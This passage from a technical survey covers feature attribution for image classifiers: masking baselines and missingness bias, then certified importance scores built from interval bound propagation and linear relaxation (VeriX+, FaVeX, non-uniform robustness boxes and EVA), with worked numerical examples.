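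Other recent proposals look for a baseline that is neutral for the particular network or task:

- *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) places the baseline on the decision boundary, where the network is undecided.
- *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) objects that an all-black or noisy image is not a plausible medical scan. It favours a counterfactual baseline, a realistic scan without the signs of the condition. The argument concerns integrated gradients but applies equally to removal.
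- Picard and colleagues search for an image that produces zeros in the network's last layer before the logits. The result looks very different from one network to another, and it removed information with less distortion than the standard baselines they tried.

These definitions of "neutral" don't coincide. An image can produce zeros in the last layer and still lie on one side of the decision boundary, because the final biases may favour a class.

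### Masked images as unfamiliar inputs

The most serious objection to removal is that masked images lie outside the training distribution. If a network was never trained on photographs with grey squares on them, its output may fall more because the squares are unusual inputs than because of what they cover.

Jain and colleagues showed that this happens. They blacked out the most important, least important or random patches of a flatworm photograph. A ResNet-50 misclassified all three versions, as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". Across ImageNet photographs with half of the patches blacked out, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze" and "carton". Blacking out the least relevant patches first also flipped its predictions rapidly. Covering the regions that LIME ranked highest changed the predictions about as fast as covering random regions,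 so the test could not distinguish a LIME map from a random one.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give a medical example. A classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but answered "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible. They measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked images (pᵢ) and on the originals (qᵢ):

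bias = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

If a network predicts "tumour" for 50% of scans and for 20% of masked scans, the bias is 0.2 × ln 0.4 + 0.8 × ln 1.6, or about 0.19. A bias of zero would mean no overall shift, although errors on individual images could still cancel out. Some shift is legitimate, because covering a tumour should make a scan look healthier. Sridhar and colleagues found that the shift persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours were most likely.

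In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, Li and Ting (2025) define an importance score as valid only if it rests on unmodified data rather than synthetic inputs, which excludes LIME and the usual sampled form of SHAP. They concede that those methods serve another aim, understanding the model over its whole input space, but consider that aim of little practical use. Their own method never queries the classifier on new images. It scores a feature by how typical its value is of the predicted class compared with the other classes. This avoids strange inputs but has a serious drawback, because two classifiers that agree on every image in the dataset get identical scores, even if one relies on the dog and the other on the snow.

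Less drastic solutions keep the masks and try to make the model's response to masked images more trustworthy. One is inpainting, which can restore the evidence the mask was meant to remove. Another is to average over many baselines, as SHAP does when it fills the gaps from other images. Averaging reduces dependence on any one colour, but the filled images are still unusual, such as a dog with pieces of a kitchen over its face.

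Training with masks can reduce the problem. Jain and colleagues retrained networks on images with half of the patches removed at random, and the ResNet's predictions then changed much less as patches were removed. However, the map then explains the retrained network, which may use different evidence from the original.

A vision transformer offers a neater solution because it can leave out some of its patches, so there is no baseline colour to affect the map. When Jain and colleagues left patches out, the network mostly kept its prediction or chose a related class, and its own LIME map beat random maps and maps from other networks in the covering test. Built-in support for missing data doesn't always solve the problem, though. Sridhar and colleagues found that it could increase the bias in XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on two tables of medical data.

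Sridhar and colleagues instead correct the network's logits without changing the network. They fit a linear transformation that uses the logits of a masked image to approximate the prediction for the original. With ten classes, it has only 110 parameters. It often reduced the bias more than retraining did, and it worked better with a separate correction for each proportion of masked patches. Because it is fitted to recover the original prediction even when the mask has hidden the tumour, it could also suppress part of a real effect. It can only recombine the class scores, which limits how much it can suppress.

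Picard and colleagues found a trade-off among the standard fillings they tested. Those that removed more information also moved images further from the network's training data. The choice of filling also affects faithfulness tests that remove pixels. For a removal-based score, the safest practice is to repeat the map with several fillings and trust only the regions that stay important.

### Too many masks to try

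Even with a perfect way to fill in hidden segments, nobody could try every mask. Fel and colleagues note that an image divided into 64 segments has 2⁶⁴ combinations of visible and hidden segments, more than 10¹⁹. Testing them all at a million masks per second would take about 585,000 years. With its default settings of 50 segments and 1,000 samples, LIME tests roughly one combination in a trillion.

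Because a RISE score is an average over sampled masks, its sampling error depends on the number of masks drawn and hardly at all on the number possible. With 8,000 masks and outputs between 0 and 1, the standard error is at most about 0.01. An error of that size can still hide small differences between pixels, and Petsiuk and colleagues report some noisy maps.

Sampling cannot rule out the worst case. If only one combination out of 10¹⁹ flips the prediction, a sample of thousands will almost certainly miss it. Even testing every combination would not be enough, because these masks either leave a segment intact or replace it with one filling, while real pixels can take many values in between. Ruling out a flipped prediction across all those values requires a certified bound.

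## Scoring one pixel at a time with certified bounds

The simplest certified importance score lets one pixel vary within ε of its original value, holds all the others fixed, and bounds how far the output can fall. It needs no baseline value and covers every value in the range instead of a few replacement values. The quality of the score depends on the bound, so IBP and linear relaxation can give the same pixel very different scores.

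### Interval bound propagation

IBP passes a range through the network where an ordinary forward pass would pass a number. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write the ranges entering a layer as a list of centres μ and a list of radii r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

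where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. At a ReLU, IBP applies the ReLU to both ends of the range. The whole calculation costs about as much as two forward passes.

Take a network with two pixels and two ReLU units:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- margin m = h₁ − h₂

At x = (1, 0.2), h₁ is 1.2, h₂ is 0.8 and the margin is 0.4. Now let x₁ vary by ε = 0.1 while x₂ stays at 0.2, ignoring for simplicity the usual upper limit of 1 on pixel values:

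1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1.
2. x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.1 and 1.3, and x₁ − x₂ between 0.7 and 0.9.
3. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
4. The margin is at least the smallest h₁ minus the largest h₂, which is 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2.

Under this bound, changing x₁ alone could lower the margin by up to 0.2. Varying x₂ instead gives the same ranges for h₁ and h₂, so the bound for x₂ is also 0.2.

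In fact x₁ has no effect on the margin. As long as both ReLUs are on, the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, so x₁ cancels. The IBP bound doesn't reflect this cancellation because it combines the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.9, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ = 1.1. The bound is exact for x₂ because x₂ = 0.1 produces both extremes at once. The IBP bound is valid for both pixels, but it makes x₁ look as important as x₂, the only pixel that affects the margin.

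Gowal and colleagues avoid part of this error by subtracting the logits before bounding them. Suppose the predicted logit is 3h, its rival is 2h, and h lies between 1 and 2. Bounded separately, the predicted logit is at least 3 and the rival is at most 4, which only guarantees a margin of at least −1. Subtracting first gives a margin of h, which is at least 1. This only helps in the last layer. The two-pixel example already subtracts first, but its bounds still don't account for the cancellation between hidden units.

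The error accumulates with depth. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) shows this for purely linear networks whose layers rotate or reflect the data without stretching it. For random layers of n units, each layer after the first makes the IBP range too wide by a further factor of about √(2n/π). With 784 units, the number of pixels in a standard handwritten-digit image, the range is about 22 times too wide after two layers and 500 times after three. The overestimate grows at the same rate when only one pixel varies.

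Training can largely remove this looseness. Gowal and colleagues found that although IBP bounds are often loose for arbitrary networks, a network trained to keep its IBP bounds small adapts until they are tight. An IBP importance map is therefore more informative for such a network than for an ordinary one. Melis and colleagues note that training with bounds tighter than IBP's consistently gives worse results, which earlier researchers attributed to a harder optimisation problem.

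### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the pixels, so it can detect cancellation. The best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. For a ReLU network it works as follows:

1. Find a range from l to u for the input y of each ReLU.
2. If the range is entirely positive, replace the ReLU with y. If it is entirely negative, replace it with 0.
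3. If the range includes both signs, the ReLU is undecided. Enclose it between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ends of its graph and has the formula u(y − l)/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1.
4. Work backwards from the margin to the pixels, substituting a line for each ReLU. For a lower bound on the margin, use the lower line where the ReLU raises the margin and the upper line where it reduces it.
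5. The result is a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the margin. Take its smallest value over the allowed range.

With ε = 0.1, both ReLUs in the two-pixel network stay on over the whole range, so the linear bounds are exact. Substitution gives 2x₂, so the possible loss is correctly 0 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂.

A larger ε shows what happens with an undecided ReLU. Let x₁ vary by 1, from 0 to 2. The input to h₁ runs from 0.2 to 2.2, so h₁ = x₁ + 0.2. The input to h₂ runs from −0.2 to 1.8, so its upper line has slope 1.8/2 = 0.9 and simplifies to 0.9x₁. The margin is then at least

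x₁ + 0.2 − 0.9x₁ = 0.1x₁ + 0.2,

which is smallest at x₁ = 0, where it equals 0.2. The true margin there is also 0.2, so linear relaxation is exact again and proves that x₁ cannot flip the prediction. IBP gives a lower bound of 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6, ten times the true loss, and leaves open the possibility that it can.

Linear relaxation is not always exact, and the result can depend on the choice of lower line. Suppose the margin is 0.3 + ReLU(t) − 0.5t, with t between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 0.3. A lower line with slope 0 or slope 1 gives a bound of −0.2, while a slope of 0.5 gives 0.3. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) classes all three lines as tightest possible, since none can be raised without crossing the ReLU. It also reports that tighter lines can produce looser bounds on the output. A later method, α-CROWN, searches for the slopes that give the best final bound.

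### Ranking pixels by their bounds

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, turned these bounds into a ranking of pixels, as part of a system called VeriX+. For each pixel k, VeriX+ lets that pixel vary between xₖ − ε and xₖ + ε, fixes the others, and uses IBP or CROWN to compute a lower bound Lₖ on the logit of the predicted class. It then sorts the pixels by Lₖ. A high lower bound means that the pixel can do little damage. An equivalent importance score is

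sₖ = f(x) − Lₖ,

the largest fall in the predicted logit f that the bound allows. VeriX+ uses the ranking to decide which pixels to test first when it searches for a certified sufficient set.

This score replaced a form of occlusion. The original system, *VeriX* (2022), measured how much the logit fell when a pixel was set to 0 or reversed, so that black became white. Like any fixed replacement, each method misses the pixels it leaves unchanged. Setting a pixel to 0 does nothing to black pixels, and reversing does nothing to pixels exactly halfway between black and white. Wu and colleagues also objected that neither change depends on ε, although the guarantee they wanted does.

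Using a range avoids these blind spots, but the score counts only decreases in the predicted logit. VeriX+ can restrict the range to valid pixel values, so a black pixel can only get brighter. If brightening it would only raise the logit, an exact bound gives the pixel a score of zero, however steep the slope. VeriX+ could also have used the upper bound on the logit, but Wu and colleagues found by experiment that the lower bound alone gave the most effective ranking.

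A full map needs one bound calculation per pixel. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, IBP takes about as much computation as 1,570 forward passes, although the calculations can run in parallel.

### Predicted logit or logit difference

A fall in the predicted logit does not threaten the prediction if the rival logits fall just as far. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, therefore score each pixel by a lower bound on the margin between the predicted logit and its rivals. They argue that the margin is the better choice because it must stay positive for the prediction to hold. Their system, FaVeX, otherwise ranks pixels much as VeriX+ does.

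In a hypothetical two-class example, brightening pixel A by ε raises both logits by 1, and darkening it by ε lowers both by 1. Brightening pixel B by ε raises the predicted class's logit by 0.4 and lowers the other class's logit by 0.4, and darkening it by ε does the reverse.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in the predicted logit | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Largest fall in the margin | 0 | 0.8 |
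| Largest fall in the margin if each logit is bounded separately | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Even with exact bounds, VeriX+ ranks A above B. FaVeX reverses the order, and if the margin is 0.6, only B can flip the prediction. But FaVeX has this advantage only if its bound captures the cancellation. If a program bounds each logit separately and then subtracts, A scores 2.0 and leads B by even more than under VeriX+.

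De Palma and colleagues compared the rankings by the size of the certified sufficient sets they led to, with smaller sets counting as better. The results were mixed. For a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, these were the average numbers of pixels over 100 images:

| Ranking | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX (occlusion-style) | 94 | 311 |
| VeriX+ (predicted logit) | 77 | 223 |
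| FaVeX with IBP (margin) | 83 | 221 |
| FaVeX with α-CROWN (margin) | 102 | 204 |

Bounding the margin with α-CROWN worked best on CIFAR-10 and worst on the digits, where even the occlusion-style ranking did better. With IBP, the margin score performed about as well as the predicted-logit score of VeriX+. The argument for the margin is sound in principle, but this test only partly supports it.

The tighter bound's failure on digits is surprising, especially since Wu and colleagues found that tighter IBP bounds produced smaller sets. This may be because the test lets many pixels vary together. In the two-pixel network, x₁ has no effect while both ReLUs are on, but it has one once h₂ is off, and changing x₂ can turn h₂ off. IBP ignores the cancellation and gives x₁ a positive score, which is wrong for x₁ alone but could be useful when other pixels vary too. Nobody appears to have tested this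 explanation.

### Single-pixel bounds for tree models

Decision trees need a different kind of bound. A tree compares individual pixels with thresholds until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees, so its output is constant between thresholds. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a gradient map would be blank.

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2019) scores each pixel of a handwritten digit by the largest change to that pixel alone that provably leaves the prediction the same. A low score therefore marks an important pixel. This reverses the approach of VeriX+ and FaVeX, which fix the size of the change and bound its effect.

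Suppose a pixel has value 0.3 and two trees contribute to the margin:

- Tree 1 adds 0.5 if the pixel is below 0.4, and otherwise subtracts 0.1.
- Tree 2 adds 0.2 if the pixel is below 0.7, and otherwise subtracts 0.4.

The margin starts at 0.7. It drops to 0.1 when the pixel reaches 0.4 and to −0.5 when it reaches 0.7. The prediction is safe for any change smaller than 0.4.

The quickest bound for an ensemble adds up the worst reachable leaf value from each tree. Like IBP, it can combine outcomes that no single image produces. For example, one tree's worst leaf may be reached only if a pixel is dark, and another's only if the same pixel is bright. Chen and colleagues tighten the bound by merging trees in small groups and keeping only the combinations of leaves that some input can reach. When only one pixel varies, the exact answer is also easy to compute, because the output can change only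 at that pixel's thresholds.

In their maps, many pixels could take any value from black to white without changing the prediction. An ordinary ensemble had some very sensitive pixels that stood out against an ensemble trained for robustness. Chen and colleagues contrast these maps with gain-based importance, the usual score for tree models, which averages how much the splits on a feature improved the fit during training. They list three differences:

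- Gain gives one map for the whole model, whereas the single-pixel bound depends on the image.
- Gain is a heuristic, whereas the bound guarantees that changes within the stated range leave the prediction alone.
- Gain generally assigns some importance to more pixels.

The last difference does not make either map more faithful. A pixel can have positive gain because it matters for other images, in which case the single-pixel bound correctly excludes it here. But the bound also excludes pixels that nearly change the prediction, so a pixel that can cut the margin from 2.8 to 0.1 gets the same score as one with no effect.

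### A certified range but not a certified ranking

For each pixel, IBP and linear relaxation certify a range that contains the output while that pixel varies within ε. The importance score is therefore an upper limit on how much that pixel alone can harm the prediction. A score near zero proves that the pixel can do almost no harm by itself, but a high score may only reflect a loose bound, as it did for x₁ under IBP.

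The order of the scores is not certified either. If pixel A scores 0.5 and pixel B scores 0.3, the true losses might be 0.1 and 0.3. Proving that one pixel matters more than another also requires a lower limit on its effect. Any actual change to that pixel gives such a limit, and the proof works if the change lowers the margin by more than the other pixel's score. In the two-pixel network, setting x₂ to 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.2. Linear relaxation proves that x₁ cannot lower it at all, so x₂ is provably more important. IBP's limit of 0.2 for x₁ is too loose to prove this.

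*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) certifies a full ranking of features for networks that process each feature in a separate small network and add up the results. The algorithm starts with a lower and an upper limit on the worst-case loss from each feature. It then uses a verifier to check whether the loss can exceed the midpoint, and either answer halves the interval. It repeats this until no two intervals overlap. If the worst-case loss from A lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and that from B between 0.35 and 0.4, one query can determine their order by proving that the worst-case loss from A is at most 0.3.

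When some intervals still overlap, a partial ranking may be possible. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), which deals with a different source of uncertainty, suggests certifying tiers of features. For example, two features might be certified to rank above a third even though their order relative to each other is unknown.

The additive structure also means that a ranking made one feature at a time still holds when several features change together, because the losses from different features add up. Ordinary networks don't guarantee this. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that two features can each be irrelevant alone but critical together. The two ears in the dog example are like this, and even an exact bound would give each ear a score of zero.

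In the tree models of Chen and colleagues, many pixels could not change the prediction on their own, whatever value they took. Yet for an ordinary ensemble of 200 trees, changing all the pixels together by at most about 0.011 each was enough, on average, to change the prediction.

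## Scoring pixels while the whole image may change

Bounds computed for one pixel at a time miss the effects of pixels changing together. Two methods capture these effects by letting all the pixels vary at once. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, give each pixel its own radius and search for the largest box of images in which the prediction provably stays the same. EVA, from Fel and colleagues, lets every pixel vary by up to the same ε and measures how much the risk of a changed prediction falls when one region stays fixed.

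### A box with a different radius for each pixel

An ordinary certificate uses the same ε for every pixel, so with two pixels the certified region is a square. The square has to stop growing when the prediction could flip, even if one of the pixels could safely move much further. Liu and colleagues let the square stretch into a rectangle. For an image x with n pixel values, they look for radii ε₁, …, εₙ that

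maximise ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ

subject to m(x′) ≥ κ for every image x′ with |x′ₖ − xₖ| ≤ εₖ at every pixel k,

where m is the margin and κ is a small positive constant. The product measures the volume of the box. In practice they minimise −Σ log εₖ, which has the same solution and is numerically more stable. A small radius marks an important pixel, because even a small change there uses up a lot of the margin.

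Suppose the margin is 1 and falls by up to 4 per unit of change in pixel A and up to 1 per unit in pixel B. The worst-case loss over a box with radii ε_A and ε_B is 4ε_A + ε_B, which must not exceed 1 (ignoring κ). The largest square has a radius of 0.2 for both pixels. The largest rectangle has radii of 0.125 for A and 0.5 for B, so each pixel uses half of the margin, and its area is 1.56 times that of the square. In any linear two-class model, the largest box gives every pixel an equal share of the margin, so pixel k gets the radius m/(n|wₖ|), where m is the margin, n is the number of pixels and wₖ is the slope of the margin with respect to pixel k.

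These radii depend on maximising the box's volume. Maximising the sum of the radii instead would give B the whole margin, with a radius of 1, and A a radius of 0. The guarantee also allows for all pixels changing at once. If only A changed, it could move by 0.25, twice its radius in the box.

Redundant evidence can make the scores arbitrary. In the earlier dog example, one visible ear is enough for the prediction, so the largest box restricts changes to one ear and leaves the other free. If the ears look alike, restricting either one gives the same volume. The method then scores one ear as important and the other as irrelevant, although the classifier treats them identically.

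### Finding the box

Nobody can compute the true worst-case margin over a box for a large network, so Liu and colleagues use certified bounds. They require the lower limit on the predicted class's logit to exceed the upper limit on every other logit by at least κ. This condition is stricter than necessary, so the box they find is safe but may be smaller than the largest safe box. Neither IBP nor linear relaxation always gives tighter limits, so they compute both at each layer and keep the tighter ones.

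With a single shared radius, a program can find the largest certifiable value by binary search. With 784 radii, it needs to know which ones to increase. The bounds change smoothly enough with the radii to have gradients, so Liu and colleagues use the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique that replaces constraints with adjustable penalties:

1. Choose a starting box.
2. Pass the box through the network and check, for each rival class, whether the constraint holds and by how much.
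3. Adjust the radii by gradient descent to increase the volume and reduce the penalty for violated constraints.
4. Update the penalty for each rival class and repeat from step 2.
5. At the end, if any constraint still fails, multiply all the radii by 0.99 until none does.

The last step ensures that the guarantee holds, but the search may still miss the largest box. A pixel can therefore have a small radius because the network is sensitive to it, because the bounds are loose, or because the search found a poor solution.

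### Larger boxes after adversarial training

Liu and colleagues measured each box by the geometric mean of its radii and compared it with the largest uniform radius they could certify. They tested fully connected networks with three hidden layers. The ratios of the average non-uniform radius to the average uniform one were:

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (three network sizes) | 1.13 to 1.18 | 2.43 to 2.77 |
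| Clothing | 1.05 | 1.47 |
| House numbers | 3.27 | 5.20 |

For the smallest digit network, the average radius rose from 0.030 to 0.035 with ordinary training and from 0.069 to 0.168 with adversarial training, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. Even a ratio of 1.13, applied in 784 directions, gives the non-uniform box more than 10⁴¹ times the volume.

On one randomly chosen digit, some radii for an adversarially trained network reached 0.4, although the attacks during training changed no pixel by more than 0.1. Liu and colleagues infer that such networks ignore many pixels and rely on fewer. That is reasonable, but a high ratio does not by itself show that a network is robust, since the ordinary house-number network had a higher ratio than any of the digit networks. Differences in the tightness of the bounds could also explain part of the gap.

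To see whether the radii made sense as importance scores, Liu and colleagues trained two networks, one ordinarily and one adversarially, to tell a handwritten 1 from a 7. The radii for the ordinary network looked like noise. For the adversarially trained network, the radii were small in the upper middle of the image, where a 7 has a horizontal stroke and a 1 does not, and large along the vertical stroke that both digits share.

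Liu and colleagues conclude that robust networks are more interpretable, which agrees with what Tsipras and colleagues found for gradients. The match with human judgement is evidence that the importance scores are plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not check whether the network relied on the horizontal stroke, for example by erasing it and measuring the effect on the margin.

### Nearly the same box for every image

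The maps for different images looked alike, so Liu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the maps' lists of radii. A value of 1 means that two boxes have the same proportions. The average over all pairs of test images was 0.977 for an ordinary digit network with 300 units per layer and 0.996 for the adversarially trained version. Liu and colleagues regard this similarity as an advantage because it gives a measure of each pixel's robustness that hardly depends on the image.

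If the boxes for a 3 and an 8 have the same proportions, the map cannot show why the network called one of them a 3, which is a drawback for a score meant to explain one image. The score then resembles the gain-based importance of tree models, which, as Chen and colleagues point out, depends only on the model. Such a map can still describe sensitivity faithfully, but sensitivity alone does not show what a particular image contributed to its own prediction. A linear two-class model, for example, has the same slopes everywhere, so its boxes should have identical proportions for every image.

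The figure of 0.977 also exaggerates the similarity. Radii are always positive, which pushes the cosine up. Liu and colleagues note that two lists of 784 random numbers between 0 and 1 already have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Suppose two maps each have a radius of 0.1 everywhere except at 20 pixels, where it is 0.01, and the two sets of 20 do not overlap. The maps have no important pixels in common, yet their cosine similarity is 0.979.

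In *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, Li, Ji and colleagues raise the same objection that large radii dominate the cosine while the important pixels have small radii. They extended the method to convolutional networks. For an adversarially trained convolutional network, the average cosine between boxes of different digits was 0.92, although the maps were visibly different. They also compared boxes using the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to rearrange one distribution into another. The average distance between two boxes was 0.057, more than the 0.045 between images of different digits.

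Li and colleagues conclude that boxes for different images differ greatly, but their results support this better for convolutional networks than for the fully connected ones that Liu and colleagues studied. For three adversarially trained, fully connected digit networks, the average distance between boxes was only 0.026 to 0.036. In the maps for such networks, every digit produced an elliptical patch of small radii, and every item of clothing produced a coat-shaped patch, even when the image showed a boot. The maps for adversarially trained convolutional networks traced the outline of the 7 or boot in the image.

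How much a box explains about a single image therefore depends on the network. Dividing each pixel's radius by its average over many images would help separate what is specific to the image from what is common to all of them, but neither group tried this.

### Separate radii for brightening and darkening

Li and colleagues also let each pixel have different radii for increases and decreases. Suppose a classifier takes one number between 0 and 1 and changes its answer at 0.5. For an input of 0.3, a symmetric range can extend only 0.2 each way, from 0.1 to 0.5, while an asymmetric range can cover 0 to 0.5. On one network that classifies clothing images, the asymmetric ranges were on average 1.33 times as wide as the symmetric ones and took little extra time to compute.

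Subtracting the downward radius from the upward one gives a signed importance score. If a pixel has more room to brighten than to darken, the prediction depends on that pixel being bright. In the map for a T-shirt, pixels in the body of the shirt had more room to brighten, and those where long sleeves would be had more room to darken. The network apparently recognised the T-shirt partly by its lack of long sleeves. Adding the two radii hides this difference, which helps explain why the unsigned maps look like coats.

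Li and colleagues say that these explanations have high fidelity by design because they come from the model's response to perturbations. Gradient and occlusion maps also come from such responses, so this argument doesn't show that the new maps are more faithful.

Their experiments with attacks provide better evidence. They took an existing attack that looks for small Euclidean changes and restricted it to the pixels with the smallest radii. For an ordinary convolutional digit network, every version of the attack succeeded on all the test images:

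| Pixels the attack could change | Average number changed | Total change | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 415 | 28.8 | 2.2 |
| Smallest radii, symmetric box | 73 | 22.7 | 2.8 |
| Smallest radii, asymmetric box | 57 | 19.5 | 3.0 |

Changing a few dozen pixels that had small certified radii was thus enough to flip every prediction, although the changes were larger in Euclidean distance. The comparison did not include pixels chosen at random or by gradient, so it does not show that certified radii identify vulnerable pixels better than a score that takes less computation.

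### Radii as a requirement

*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) uses unequal radii to train and certify networks that detect malware, bad credit risks and spam. Two versions of the method give larger radii to more important features, with importance measured by Shapley values or by correlation with the label. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, read a large radius as a sign that a feature is unimportant.

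The two approaches are compatible because they use radii for different purposes. Liu and colleagues measure how much change a finished network tolerates. Their radius is an importance score, unlike that of Erdemir and colleagues, who decide in advance how much change a network should tolerate and require the most tolerance in the features that matter most.

Erdemir and colleagues also object that the box of Liu and colleagues doesn't account for correlations in the data. It includes every combination of changes within the radii, even those that would never occur. Liu and colleagues had already suggested rotating the box to capture such correlations. Erdemir and colleagues use the covariance of the data to stretch and tilt the allowed region. For a spam detector trained with equal radii, they certified 80% of 1,000 spam accounts over regions of this kind, compared with 35% over regions with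 equal radii. These percentages are not directly comparable as measures of robustness, because the regions contain different perturbations. A tilted region also has no separate radius for each feature, so it doesn't directly provide importance scores.

### Adversarial overlap and EVA

Fel and colleagues keep the same ε for every pixel. They define the adversarial overlap as the largest amount by which any rival class j can exceed the predicted class i:

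AO(x, B) = max [fⱼ(x + δ) − fᵢ(x + δ)],

where the maximum is over all rival classes and all perturbations δ in the ε-ball B. The overlap is the worst-case margin with its sign reversed. An overlap of 0.5 means that some perturbation puts a rival class 0.5 ahead, and an overlap of −0.5 means that the predicted class always stays at least 0.5 ahead.

Since an attack can miss the worst perturbation, EVA, short for "Explaining using Verified perturbation Analysis", uses a certified upper bound:

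AO⁺(x, B) = (highest upper limit on any rival logit) − (lower limit on the predicted logit).

The score of a region R is the fall in this bound when R must keep its original pixel values:

EVA(R) = AO⁺(x, B) − AO⁺(x, B_R),

where B_R contains only the perturbations that leave R unchanged. Suppose the bound is 3.0 when everything can vary, −0.5 when the dog's head stays fixed and 2.9 when a patch of grass stays fixed. The head scores 3.5 and the grass 0.1. Fel and colleagues divide each image into a 12 by 12 grid, so one map needs 145 bound calculations: one with every pixel free and one for each of the 144 cells.

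EVA measures how much fixing a region protects the prediction while the rest of the image changes, whereas a single-pixel bound measures the damage from changing one pixel while the rest stays fixed. In the dog example, the dog logit is 10 if either ear is visible and 0 otherwise. If the rival logit is always 5, the bounds are exact and ε is large enough to hide an ear, the overlap is 5 − 0 = 5 when the whole image can change. Fixing either ear lowers it to 5 − 10 = −5, so each ear scores 10, compared with 0 under occlusion.

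EVA fails in the opposite case, where the classifier needs both ears and hiding either one flips the prediction. Fixing either ear still lets a perturbation hide the other, so the overlap stays at 5 and both ears score 0. Occlusion gives each ear 10. Fel and colleagues prove an optimality result for EVA, but it doesn't cover this case because it assumes that there is only one closest adversarial perturbation.

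Fel and colleagues set ε to 0.5 for digits and CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about sixteen times the usual radius of 8/255 and lets a mid-grey pixel take any value. Predictions rarely stay the same under such large perturbations, but EVA does not require them to, because it can rank regions by how much the bound falls even if the bound stays positive throughout.

### What the guarantee covers

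EVA guarantees each upper bound on the overlap, but not the importance score, which is the difference between two of these bounds. Suppose the true overlap is 1.0 when every pixel can change and 0.8 when region R is fixed, a fall of 0.2. Upper bounds of 3.0 and 1.5 would be valid and give R a score of 1.5, while bounds of 1.1 and 1.1 would also be valid and give it a score of 0. The score can therefore be too high or too low. Certifying an upper bound on the true fall would require a lower bound on the overlap with R fixed.

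The errors can be large. On handwritten digits, the average upper bound on the overlap was 4.58 with IBP and 1.55 with the tightest combination of methods that Fel and colleagues tried. Since the true overlap can't exceed either bound, IBP overestimated it by at least 3.03 on average. This error matters less if it is about the same with and without the region fixed, because most of it then cancels in the subtraction.

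Bounding each logit separately gives valid certificates, but it causes errors that may not cancel. In an example from Boumazouza and colleagues, a picture of a 7 is safe within an ε of 0.05 if the lower bound for "7" exceeds the upper bound for "1". Because the bounds are separate, EVA can still give a high score to a region that moves both logits together and leaves the margin unchanged, as pixel A does in the comparison of VeriX+ and FaVeX.

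Suppose a network has the logits

- bird = 5 + s + t
- cat = 3 + s − t

where region A controls s, between −2 and 2, and region B controls t, between −0.5 and 0.5. Both are 0 in the original image. The margin is 2 + 2t, so region A has no effect on it.

| | Exact overlap | Separate logit bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything free | −1 | 3 |
| Region A fixed | −1 | −1 |
| Region B fixed | −2 | 2 |
| Score of A | 0 | 4 |
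| Score of B | 1 | 1 |

With separate bounds, the irrelevant region A scores four times as high as region B, and the bound with everything free fails to prove that the prediction is safe. Tighter bounds on the individual logits cannot fix this, because even exact bounds would give the same result. Bounding the difference between the logits can fix it if the method accounts for the effect of s on both. Linear relaxation does so here, but it needs a separate bound for each rival class.

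The non-uniform box has the same weakness, because Liu and colleagues also bound the logits separately. A pixel that raises or lowers all the logits together gets a small radius and looks important, although it may have no effect on the prediction.

### The hybrid version for ImageNet

Certified bounds for a network as large as VGG-16, a standard ImageNet classifier, are either too loose or too expensive for EVA. Fel and colleagues therefore introduced a hybrid version that samples the first part of the network and uses certified bounds only for the last part:

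1. Draw random perturbations from the ε-ball and run them through the network up to its last hidden layer, which has 4,096 units.
2. Record the lowest and highest value of each unit.
3. Treat these values as ranges and compute certified bounds on the logits from there.
4. Repeat with each region fixed and take the fall in the overlap as before.

The sampled ranges always lie within the true ranges, because no finite sample includes every perturbation. The gap can be very large. For example, if a unit adds up all 150,528 numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, raising every number by ε raises the unit by 150,528ε. If the changes are random and independent, most of them cancel, and the largest rise among 10,000 samples would typically be about 860ε, less than 1% of the maximum. Real units are more complicated, but random perturbations are similarly unlikely to come close to the worst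 case.

The hybrid version also errs in the other direction, because its last step treats the 4,096 ranges as independent and so includes combinations of values that no image could produce. The overlap it reports can therefore be above or below the true one, and the certified last step provides no guarantee about perturbations of the image.

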